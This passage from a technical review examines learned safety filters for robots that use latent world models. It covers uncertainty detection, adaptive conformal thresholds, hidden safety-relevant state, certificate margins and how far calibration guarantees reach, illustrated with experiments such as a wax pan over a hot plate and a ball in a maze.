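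The result weakens the case for UNISafe but doesn't refute it. The ensemble's uncertainty still rises when a run first enters unfamiliar territory, and the minimum in the safety Bellman equation keeps that low margin even if uncertainty falls at later steps. While the robot is running, each new image also corrects the latent state. The errors that go undetected build up slowly from a familiar start, and they can distort the critic during training.

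*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is designed to carry early doubt forward through an imagined run. The model estimates how much evidence S supports each transition and computes the doubt as 2/(2 + S). By this measure, a standard DreamerV3 model is equivalent to one with S = 198 for every transition, a constant doubt of 1%. The new model multiplies its trust from step to step along the imagined run. With a doubt of 5% at every step, trust falls to 44% after 20 steps. In one simulated test, the model raised an alarm before all 20 falls, whereas the entropy of its predictions gave no alarm before any of them.

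A change in the world is harder to detect in advance. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a Dubins car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty did not rise when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the uncertainty showed no difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

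An ensemble can be expected to behave this way. The car's position, heading and steering command were all familiar, so the predictors agreed on the next state. Nothing in their inputs indicated that the car would travel further than before, so only the next observation could reveal the mistake.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present a filter called ACoFi that learns from such observations while the robot runs. After each step, it compares the critic's earlier score with the safety Bellman target y, which it can now compute from the new observation:

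score = max{ Q(z, a) − y, 0 }

A positive score means that the critic was too optimistic. ACoFi keeps a list of these scores and derives an allowance q from them. It lets the next nominal action through only if

Q(z, a) > q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z)

With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.5, an action needs a score above about 0.11 when q is zero, and above 0.41 if recent errors have raised q to 0.3.

Ordinary conformal calibration would not work here because consecutive steps are not exchangeable. ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference, which corrects itself instead. The allowance q is the level that a share αₜ of the past scores exceed, and αₜ changes after every step:

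αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the designer accepts, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20% whatever the data look like.

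In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the safety value dropped below zero on an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. Both filters slowed the car so much that it reached only about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

Huriot and colleagues counted the steps on which the learned value was too low, but did not report collisions. Their guarantee also concerns the learned value. If the critic is wrong in a consistent way, both the guarantee and the measurements can look good while the robot hits things.

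Cao and Bansal found this problem in the slippery zone. After the car sped up, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps and the threshold did not rise, so the car collided. The critic had learned in a model without slippery ground. The critic's score before a step and its target afterwards agreed, but both were too optimistic.

### Searching around the predicted state

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step they compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder infers from the new image:

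e = ‖z − ẑ‖

In the slippery zone, this error rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The filter turns recent errors into a radius r, using the same adaptive rule as ACoFi, and evaluates the next action by the worst value within that distance of the predicted state:

V̄(ẑ) = lowest V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, and the value falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.2, the worst value is 0.34, so the action passes a threshold of 0.15. With a radius of 1, the worst value is 0.10, so the fallback policy takes over. The filter therefore rarely intervenes when the world model is good, and intervenes more often when it is bad. On the slippery ground, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car past the obstacle.

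The radius has an upper limit because points far from the prediction may not correspond to any real scene. Cao and Bansal set this limit from held-out runs, much as UNISafe sets its threshold. The search starts with the radius at this limit, before the filter has recorded any errors. It looks for a low value by repeatedly stepping downhill in V and moving back inside the radius whenever it leaves. The search can stop at a local minimum, so the true worst value may be lower.

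The researchers compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Without disturbances, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. The researchers then disturbed the world model by changing its time step or feeding it delayed images. Under these conditions UNISafe failed least often, but it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and the arm frequently stalled. The new filter finished more tasks than any other and failed much less often than ACoFi or the plain filter, although it too left more tasks unfinished than it had without disturbances.

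### 480 throws

The hardware test used the arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter should prevent the failed throws without spoiling the successful ones.

| Condition | Filters that rescued many failed throws |
|---|---|
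| Like the training data | All four |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | UNISafe, Cao and Bansal's filter |
| Images delayed by ten steps | Mainly Cao and Bansal's filter |

UNISafe handled the jerk well because the movement itself was unfamiliar. With delayed images, each image and each command probably looked familiar on its own, and only their combination over time was wrong. The best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's filter when images were delayed.

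Searching for the worst value slows the filter to 39.6 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17.2 to 18.1 for the others, but it can still run at 15 steps a second.

As in the Jenga test, the commands were recorded, so they could not change in response to the filter's interventions. The replays therefore show whether a filter acts in time, but they provide little evidence about whether a task policy could continue afterwards.

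### What the coverage theorem allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. Over a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal,

share of steps with e > r ≤ α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT)

An error can exceed the radius by exceeding either the adaptive radius or the upper limit, and the proof adds up the two cases. The calibration runs ensure, with probability 1 − α_cal, that errors exceed the upper limit on at most a fraction α_traj of the steps.

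The bound for the adaptive radius follows from the update rule. Over T steps, the total change in αₜ is λ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the adaptive radius becomes infinite, so no error can occur and αₜ rises again. The total change is therefore at most max{α, 1 − α} + λ, and dividing by λ bounds the number of errors in excess of αT.

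The simulated arm used α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and α_cal = 0.05. These values limit the number of surplus errors to at most 0.85/0.05 = 17, however long the run lasts.

| Length of run | Simulation settings (95% probability) | Hardware settings (75% probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 98% | No limit |
| 100 steps | 47% | 62% |
| 1,000 steps | 32% | 47% |

The theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47 steps of a 100-step run. On the real arm, both α_traj and α_cal were 0.25, so the limit is looser and holds with a lower probability. For runs of up to 30 steps, or two seconds, it allows the error to exceed the radius at every step.

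These are upper limits, and the filter may do much better in practice. But even a tight limit would apply to prediction errors, not failures. A filter could predict well while the arm moves through empty space and make all the errors the limit allows during the throw.

Staying within the radius also gives less protection than it seems to. It ensures that the true worst value in the search region is no higher than the critic's value for the state the robot actually reaches. That value may still be too high, because the critic learned what happens next from the same faulty model. On slippery ground, for instance, the critic's value is based on the car moving at normal speed from the next step onwards.

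The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that a filter can violate this assumption by making recovery movements that those runs don't contain, and they describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. The method also depends on the encoder, because if the latent state doesn't reflect a mistake, the measured error stays small and the radius does not grow.

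## Safety information that the latent state leaves out

A filter can fail even when its world model predicts every latent state correctly, because the latent state may lack the quantity that determines whether the robot is safe. A better encoder can fix this if the original one discarded that quantity while compressing the image, but not if the sensor never recorded it, as with the sweets hidden in their wrapper.

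A robot can perform well on its task even when its latent state leaves out safety information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the robot needs to know to choose a safe action.

### A pan left on the hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied missing sensor information in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. In their first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. A thermal camera measures the heat directly, while a colour camera shows at most that some of the wax has melted. They recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the pan up and down, and labelled the runs automatically from the thermal images. They trained one latent filter on colour images alone and another on images from both cameras.

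In the test, the nominal policy held the pan over the plate. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. Its monitor triggered, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was.

In a simulated version of the task, a car heats up while it is on a round hot plate and cools down elsewhere, and the colour image shows a burn only after the car has left the plate. When the car starts at rest on the plate, still cool, the filter with thermal images accelerates it off in time, but the colour-only filter keeps it there. In the colour-only filter's world model, imagined runs that stay on the plate never show a burn, whereas some that leave it do. The safety Bellman equation therefore gives staying the higher value, and the fallback policy learns to keep burns from becoming visible rather than to prevent them.

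### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap because the observations do not show whether the system is safe now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a failure once it has happened but are not enough to predict it. Their example is an arm tilting an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. Rice on the table is easy to see, but a full bottle and an empty one look the same to a camera until the rice comes out. This explains why the colour-only model, as reported earlier, rated more than half of the spill-causing action sequences unlikely to spill. A touch sensor helps to tell the full bottle from the empty one.

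The team proposes a test for each gap. The one for estimation gaps uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score of 0 if the observation carries no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. H(Y | X) is hard to compute, so the team trains a linear classifier on the encoder's output and uses its average log loss instead. On average that loss cannot be lower than the true H(Y | X), so the resulting score is a lower bound on the true score.

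For the wax, the score was 0.22 with colour images, 0.80 with thermal images and 0.85 with both. Accuracy separates the sensors less clearly. In the car simulation, the classifier was right 86% of the time with colour images and 98% with thermal images, although the information scores were 0.18 and 0.91. Roughly 70% of the states in that simulation were safe, so a classifier that labelled every state "safe" would have been right about 70% of the time.

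The classifier works on the encoder's output, so a low score could mean that the camera didn't capture the information, the encoder discarded it, or the classifier is too simple to extract it. An engineer could narrow down the cause by training a larger network directly on the images and labels. If that network does much better, the images contain the information.

To test for a prediction gap, the team gives the world model a few real frames, has it predict the next 16 steps under the recorded actions and compares the predicted outcome with the real one. On the rice task, the F1 score was 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it, a small difference because many of the sequences were easy. The benefit of touch was clearer in the sequences on which the two models disagreed, roughly one in a hundred. The model with touch was right in 75% of these, and about half of the colour-only model's mistakes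 were spills that it had rated safe.

### Borrowing a sensor for training

A robot may need the thermal camera only while engineers collect data. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. The last column of the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the wax's brightness in the thermal image when the filter intervened. The wax counts as overheated above 0.75.

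| World model | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Both cameras | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour images, trained to reconstruct both | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter learned from the thermal images that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating, but it did not learn when to lift it. Its 16-step predictions reached an F1 score of 0.94, close to the 0.99 of the model with both cameras. However, its colour images contain no more information than before, and its mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. Since it cannot measure the heat, it intervenes earlier on average and at widely varying temperatures.

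*PIGDreamer* (2025) describes a related approach for robots that learn by trial and error. It trains one world model on the robot's observations and another on the true state, and aligns the first model's latent states with the second's. Its critics also receive privileged information, which is possible because only the policy and the observation-based model run on the robot. A safety filter can use the same alignment but not a privileged critic, because it needs its critic while the robot is running.

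### Paying for missing information with caution

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold of the model-predictive shield described earlier. They recorded 50 spills and the failure probability the model had predicted for each. With an accepted miss rate of 12%, conformal calibration sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these probabilities. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only shield stops any sequence with a predicted risk of 2% or more.

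| Pours allowed, out of 50 | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both shields let through 7 of 50 spills, which is consistent with the 12% target. The shields differed on empty bottles, which are harmless to pour. The colour-only shield treated these almost exactly like full ones, so it met the target by refusing nearly everything.

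### What the encoder throws away

In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) measured how much vision-based models capture about physical force. They froze 13 image, video, world and robot-policy models and trained a simple linear readout on each, using videos with synchronised force measurements. The readouts from all the models detected reasonably well when contact occurred, but none explained more than 17% of the variation in contact force. On a dataset of people opening doors and drawers, most predicted force less accurately than always guessing the average.

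The camera misses some information, and the model's features leave out more that the images do contain. Fine-tuning the best model, V-JEPA, on force labels from a robot dataset raised the share of variation it explained there from 10% to 23%, using the same images. Training on ordinary robot data, without force labels, did not reliably help. *TouchBench* (2026), a small benchmark of 900 clips, reports a similar pattern. Vision-language models performed near chance on physical properties hidden from the camera, but fine-tuned video models recovered some of these properties from visual clues.

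An encoder can discard the most dangerous part of the state even when its training loss is at its minimum. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting the next latent state instead of the next image. An extra loss term keeps the latent states spread out so that the encoder doesn't map every image to the same latent state.

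Suppose one part of the physical state settles by itself and the other grows unless a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a balanced pole. If the settling part evolves independently of the growing part, an encoder can keep only the settling part, predict it perfectly, and rescale it to spread the latent states out as required. This minimises both loss terms, but a controller that relies on the latent state cannot stabilise the system because the latent state omits the growing part.

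As a remedy, Toso and colleagues also train the model to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short window. For linear systems with varied enough actions, they prove that if the reconstruction is exact, the latent state keeps every direction of the state that the actions can reach within the window. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, a linear controller built on the latent state succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard losses and in all ten with action reconstruction. A planner that searched over action sequences succeeded in all ten trials with the standard encoders too, so those encoders had not lost everything. Action reconstruction also does little to make the encoder keep information about things the robot cannot move, such as a fixed obstacle.

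A single image can lack information that a sequence contains, such as speed. Tabbara and colleagues note that without a separate speed measurement, the latent state has to combine several frames or retain information from earlier ones.

### States that share a latent state

A fiber is the set of all physical states that produce the same latent state. If the only sensor is a colour camera, a cool pan and an overheated pan that look alike in the images lie on the same fiber. A filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action makes the same decision about that action for every state on a fiber. If the action is safe from one of these states and unsafe from another, the filter is wrong about at least one of them, however well trained its critic is.

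Fibers also make the difference between the two kinds of loss precise. The camera maps states to images, and the encoder maps images to latent states. States with the same image get the same latent state, so each fiber consists of one or more groups, each containing the states that produce a particular image. A new encoder can separate the groups, but no function of the image can separate states within a group.

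### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, ask when such a loss makes a safety certificate impossible. By a certificate they mean a function of the latent state that never exceeds the true margin of any reachable state, so that a positive value guarantees safety. They answer with an example that has two coordinates:

ẋ₁ = u,  ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂,  ℓ = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂

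The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so z = x₁. The latent model ż = u is exact. If x₁ starts at 0 and the controller applies no input, z and u both stay at 0.

If x₂ also starts at 0, it stays there and the margin remains 1 forever. If it starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, and the margin is 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which turns negative after three seconds and is about −1,100 after ten. Both runs have the same latent states, the same actions and zero prediction error, so no monitor that relies on these signals can distinguish them. The filter of Cao and Bansal becomes more cautious when prediction errors grow, so it would not react. Neither would an ensemble whose members have all learned the exact latent model. A controller that reads only z acts identically in both runs, so the gap between their hidden coordinates keeps growing whatever actions it takes.

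No certificate exists either. Its value at z = 0 would have to be at or below the margin of every reachable state with that latent state, and these margins have no lower limit. Three conditions together cause this:

- The hidden coordinate never affects the latent state. If the first equation were ẋ₁ = u + 0.01x₂, a monitor could calculate x₂ as (ż − u)/0.01. The weaker the link, the more this amplifies noise. Here, an error of 0.1 in ż would become an error of 10 in x₂.
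- The hidden coordinate is unstable. If it settled down instead, it would stay within a band, and the designer could allow for the worst value in that band.
- The harm has no limit, because the margin keeps falling as the hidden coordinate grows.

Changing only the third condition restores a certificate. Replace x₂ in the margin by tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1:

ℓ = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂) ≥ 0.5 − x₁

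A filter that keeps x₁ at or below 0.5 is now safe for any value of the hidden coordinate, even though that coordinate is still unobserved and unstable.

Such a certificate can still be useless. If the margin never falls below −1, as with a failure classifier whose output has a fixed range, a function that always equals −1 meets the definition but classifies no state as safe. For a real filter, how much freedom the certificate leaves the robot to act therefore matters more than whether a certificate exists.

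Mootz and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation of a cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 metres to either side. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. In two runs, the pole moved identically. One cart started at rest in the middle and left the track after 9 seconds. The other started 1.5 metres from the middle, already moving, and left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Without friction, the cart's position does not affect the pole, so dropping it did not make the latent model less accurate.

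They also trained 60 small encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. Half were trained with an extra loss term that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent state, which reduced the typical error in reading the position from 14 centimetres to under 1. Prediction error could not be used to identify the better encoders, and was on average higher for those with the extra term. They could be identified by how much the margin varied among states with nearly the same latent state, where the median was 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for the others. However, these encoders received the true state, and estimating the variation also requires the true state, which is not available for a bag of sweets.

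### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure that needs only recorded transitions with safe or unsafe labels, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. Take 100 safe and 20 unsafe transitions in four cells:

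| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe and unsafe transitions, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept no unsafe transition has to refuse B, C and D, which together contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions. It can accept A, so it need not refuse any more. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse, and the same argument works for any table.

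The requirement is strict. If the filter were allowed to accept one of the 20 unsafe transitions, it could accept all of cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe ones. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlaps are comparable only between encoders at the same resolution.

### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter for a ball that a planner steers through a simulated U-shaped maze. The ball's position and speed come from separate sensors, but a fixed block, placed at random in each episode, appears only in the camera images. The fallback policy is to brake. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

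In the first design, a classifier uses the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the labels to train a separate encoder whose latent state has only 20 numbers. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| | Classifier on the world model | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
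|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, those due to the block | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The filter with the separate encoder thus removed most of the contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters often braked until the episode ran out of time.

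The first two encoders had lost the block. The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, the second 10% and the third 86%. The cameras had recorded the block in every scene, so the information was lost in the encoder. The world model's training included the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, but no action moves the block, which may be why the encoder dropped it. The overall miss rate hid the problem because it also counted the many unsafe actions that would have hit a wall anyway.

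The deployed filters use classifiers that can treat states in the same cell differently, so their refusal rates can be lower than the overlap. The first filter refused 30% of safe actions, although its overlap was about 0.96. When the latent states were divided into 200 cells instead of 100, the overlaps fell to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37. The separate encoder still did best, but with 50 cells the first two designs swapped ranks.

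The separate encoder's filter also had the most wall contacts of the three, twice as many as a reference filter with access to the full state (3%). A filter that stops the ball less often gives it more chances to hit something. The team also calibrated the filters on random actions, and the planner's actions may be harder to judge. For the third design, the planner test used a different classifier, which was trained together with its encoder and refused 19% of safe actions in the recorded data instead of 16%.

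All these results come from one maze and one world model. The first two designs were each trained only once. The second used only one weight for the safety labels, and a larger weight might have made its encoder keep information about the block.

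## Which guarantees are lost and what remains

One filter in the maze experiment met its guarantee of accepting only about 2% of unsafe actions, yet it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The guarantee applied to unsafe actions overall and did not cover the block separately. Most guarantees for learned filters are narrow in this way, so it matters exactly what each one covers.

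### The five premises with learned parts

The table lists what replaces each classical premise in a learned filter and the strongest claim an engineer can usually still support.

| Classical premise | Learned replacement | What can still be claimed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics are exact | Latent predictor | Prediction errors stay below a measured limit on a stated share of steps | New steps resemble the calibration data |
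| The failure set is exact | Classifier trained on labels | The classifier misses at most a stated share of failures | New failures resemble the labelled ones and are visible to the sensors |
| The state is known | Encoder of recent observations | States with the same latent state differ in safety by at most a bounded amount | Someone can bound that amount, which takes knowledge of the true state |
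| The value is solved exactly | Trained critic and fallback policy | The fallback keeps a stated share of starting states safe | Test starts resemble those in use, and the tests use the real system or an accurate simulator |
| The disturbance stays within its bound | Limit on prediction error or uncertainty | Familiar transitions rarely exceed the limit | Nothing new disturbs the system |

The classical theorem covers every nominal policy and all future time because at every step some action keeps the system in the safe set. The claims in the third column concern shares of cases, which is not enough to extend safety from each step to the next indefinitely. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only 37%.

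The critic's errors also have no known direction, even though discounting alone can only make an avoid-only value too optimistic.

### Parts and whole systems

Most of these claims are about one component. A classifier may catch 95% of spills in held-out images, and a predictor may stay within its error limit on 95% of steps. The first 5% error rate is a share of images and the second is a share of steps, so neither rate, nor their sum, measures how often the robot spills something.

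The system can also fail when one of its components works. With the colour-only filter over the hot plate, for example, the monitor triggered but the fallback rarely lifted the pan.

There are two ways to get assurance about the whole system. One is to connect the components in a proof that includes a margin for each error. The other is to run the complete system and count failures.

A proof without such margins is still possible when the equations of motion are known, as they are for the ten-variable quadrotor of Yun and colleagues. Even then, the filter checks the simulated fallback only at a finite set of times, so the theory requires smoothness conditions to cover the times in between.

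### A proof with two margins

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how a barrier function on latent states can protect the physical system. Let φ(z) be the barrier. The controller chooses actions that satisfy the usual condition according to the latent model:

φ̇ ≥ −αφ

The real system does not follow the latent model exactly. Let η be the largest difference between the predicted and the true rate of change of the latent state, and let L be the most that φ can change per unit of latent distance. The true rate of change then satisfies only

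φ̇ ≥ −αφ − Lη

When φ falls to −Lη/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. The model error therefore lowers the guaranteed bound on φ by Lη/α.

This limits φ, but φ has the same value for every physical state with the same latent state, and those states may not be equally safe. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for this. For each latent state, they choose one reachable physical state as a reference and require its true margin ℓ to be at least φ(z). The fiber defect D is the most by which ℓ at any other reachable state with that latent state falls below the reference. If the system starts with φ at or above −Lη/α, then at all times

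ℓ(x) ≥ φ(z) − D ≥ −(Lη/α + D)

If L = 2, η = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.3, the model error lowers the guaranteed minimum of φ by 2 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.2, and subtracting D puts the floor on the true margin at −0.5. A negative floor permits failure, so the designer has to tighten the barrier by replacing φ with φ − 0.5. If φ − 0.5 satisfies the barrier condition, φ never falls below −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the true margin is at least 0.3 − D = 0.

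The designer has to check the condition again because it is now stricter. Where φ = 0.5, the original barrier let φ fall by up to 0.25 per second, but the tightened one doesn't let it fall at all. The robot may have no action that keeps φ from falling. If φ never exceeds 0.5 anywhere, the tightened barrier leaves the robot no region to operate in.

Lutkus and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee holds. A simulated car must stay at least 4.5 units from another car while an unmodelled disturbance pushes it at up to 1 unit per second. The latent state consists of the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading, so it contains everything the distance depends on, and D is zero. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5. The car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5, even though the disturbance always pushed the cars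 together. The team chose this encoder by hand and knew the limit on the disturbance.

### Why a camera system has no usable η or D

The margins have to cover the worst case over a whole region, but recorded data contain only samples from it. The largest prediction error in a million recorded steps is a lower bound on η, because an unrecorded state may have a larger error. Conformal calibration can bound the error on 99% of steps, but the proof requires a bound on all of them.

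Even a small η can take up much of the available margin. In another experiment, Lutkus and colleagues learned a two-number latent state for a cart that balances a pole, a system with only four state variables, and estimated a model error of 0.0183. Their stability theorem for discrete time steps has the same structure and multiplies the error by L/(1 − ρ), where ρ plays a role like that of α. With L = 25.6 and ρ = 0.85, the margin was 3.13, nearly half of the 6.71 available. They estimated these quantities on a grid of states and note that this does not rigorously verify the system. A grid over camera images is infeasible, and they leave control from images to future work.

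D is harder still, because it compares the true safety of different physical states. For the bag of sweets, an engineer would need to know every arrangement the robot could produce that gives the same pair of images, and how close each one is to spilling. If states are labelled only as safe or unsafe, D equals 1 as soon as one safe and one unsafe state share a latent state, so it doesn't help in comparing encoders.

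D also depends on how the hidden part of the system moves. Mootz and colleagues vary their two-coordinate example so that the hidden coordinate settles instead of growing. If it settles at a rate of 0.8, the true margin can fall to 0.1. At a rate of 0.5 the margin approaches zero, and at 0.25 it approaches −0.5. The latent barrier is always 0.5, and these cases cannot be distinguished from the latent state alone.

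They also estimated both margins for the cart-and-pole encoders described in the previous section. With α = 4, the estimated bound left some room to operate for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to preserve the cart's position, but for none of the 29 plain encoders they evaluated. For the encoders that preserved position, the count rose from 3 of 30 at α = 1 to all 30 at α = 8, because a larger α reduces the effect of the model error. It does not change D, and the count for the plain encoders stayed at zero throughout.

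In use, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. When the bound leaves no room, the proof cannot rule out failure, but the system may still work. The estimates came from samples of the true state, so they do not certify the good encoders either. For now, the two margins are most useful for comparing encoders in a simulator. The analysis also assumes that the encoder is a smooth function of the current state, and whether it extends to world models with memory or discrete latent states is an open question.

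### What a calibrated threshold promises

Calibration accepts a stated error rate instead of covering the worst case. Mootz and colleagues prove that the conformal rule from the first section bounds the rate at which their maze filters miss hazards. A hazard is a proposed action after which the fallback policy can no longer prevent a failure. With n held-out hazards and an accepted miss rate δ, the filter misses a new hazard from the same source with a probability of at most δ, as long as δ(n + 1) is at least 1.

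A 2% miss rate therefore needs at least 49 hazards. With exactly 49, the threshold is the score of the hazard that looks safest, so one wrong label can move it a long way. The maze filters used 598 hazards, each from a different recorded episode, so the threshold was the 11th highest score.

The 2% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 49 hazards in the calibration set, the resulting threshold has an 8% chance of missing more than 5% of new hazards, and with 598 that chance is negligible.

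A stricter limit on the miss rate requires more hazards and leads filters to block more safe actions. The table lists the minimum number of hazards for each miss rate and the share of safe actions that two of the maze filters blocked at that rate.

| Accepted miss rate | Hazards needed | Refused, world-model encoder | Refused, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 49 | 30% | 16% |
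| 1% | 99 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 499 | 67% | 28% |

The limit applies to each hazardous proposal. If a filter misses 2% of hazards and the nominal policy proposes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. After 50, it is 64%. Depending on how often the nominal policy proposes hazards, reaching 50 may take an afternoon or several months, so the same threshold can result in very different failure rates over time.

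### The fallback has to work

Blocking a hazardous action helps only if the action that replaces it is safe. The theorem therefore assumes that the fallback brings the system, without a failure on the way, into a set of states where it can stay. In the maze, the team checked 2,500 runs of its braking fallback, and in every run the ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards.

A learned fallback rarely has such a record. The image-based fallback for the Dubins car failed from 4% of the starts that an exact controller could have kept safe. If a filter misses 2% of hazards and its fallback fails in 4% of the remaining cases, about 5.9% of hazardous proposals end in failure, nearly three times the calibrated 2%. False alarms add to the failures because they also hand control to the fallback.

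The definition of a hazard also depends on the fallback. An action may be recoverable with one fallback but not with another, so an engineer who retrains the fallback has to relabel the hazards and recalibrate. Retraining the encoder or the critic also requires recalibration, because the proof assumes that both were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration hazards.

### How a filter undermines its own calibration

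Calibration data usually come from runs without the filter, and switching it on changes which hazards the robot meets.

Suppose that 95% of hazards in the unfiltered runs are violent jerks of the bag, and the filter misses 0.5% of them. The other 5% are slow tilts, and it misses 30% of those. The overall miss rate is about 2%, as required. When the filter is on, it blocks the jerks, and the nominal policy shifts to other movements until half of its hazardous proposals are slow tilts. The miss rate is now about 15%, even though the critic and threshold are unchanged.

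Mootz and colleagues, who calibrated the maze filters on random actions, name the extension to a planner's actions as future work.

Calibrating with the filter on would make the data more like what the robot encounters in actual use. But the engineer then has to find out which blocked actions were really hazardous by carrying them out in a simulator or with an inexpensive object in the gripper. Changing the threshold in response to the results changes the robot's behaviour again.

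The methods described earlier that adjust the threshold during operation do not need exchangeability for that adjustment, but they limit errors of the critic or the world model rather than failures.

Seo and colleagues calibrate UNISafe on whole runs, which accounts for the dependence between steps but still assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. This assumption is awkward for an uncertainty detector, whose purpose is to detect departures from that distribution.

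### Counting clean runs

Running the complete system tests the encoder, critic, threshold, fallback and nominal policy together, without assuming how their errors combine. But it requires many runs that represent actual use.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. In the hot-plate experiment, the filter with both cameras succeeded in all 20 trials. A system with a 14% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the engineer cannot rule out failure rates up to about 14%.

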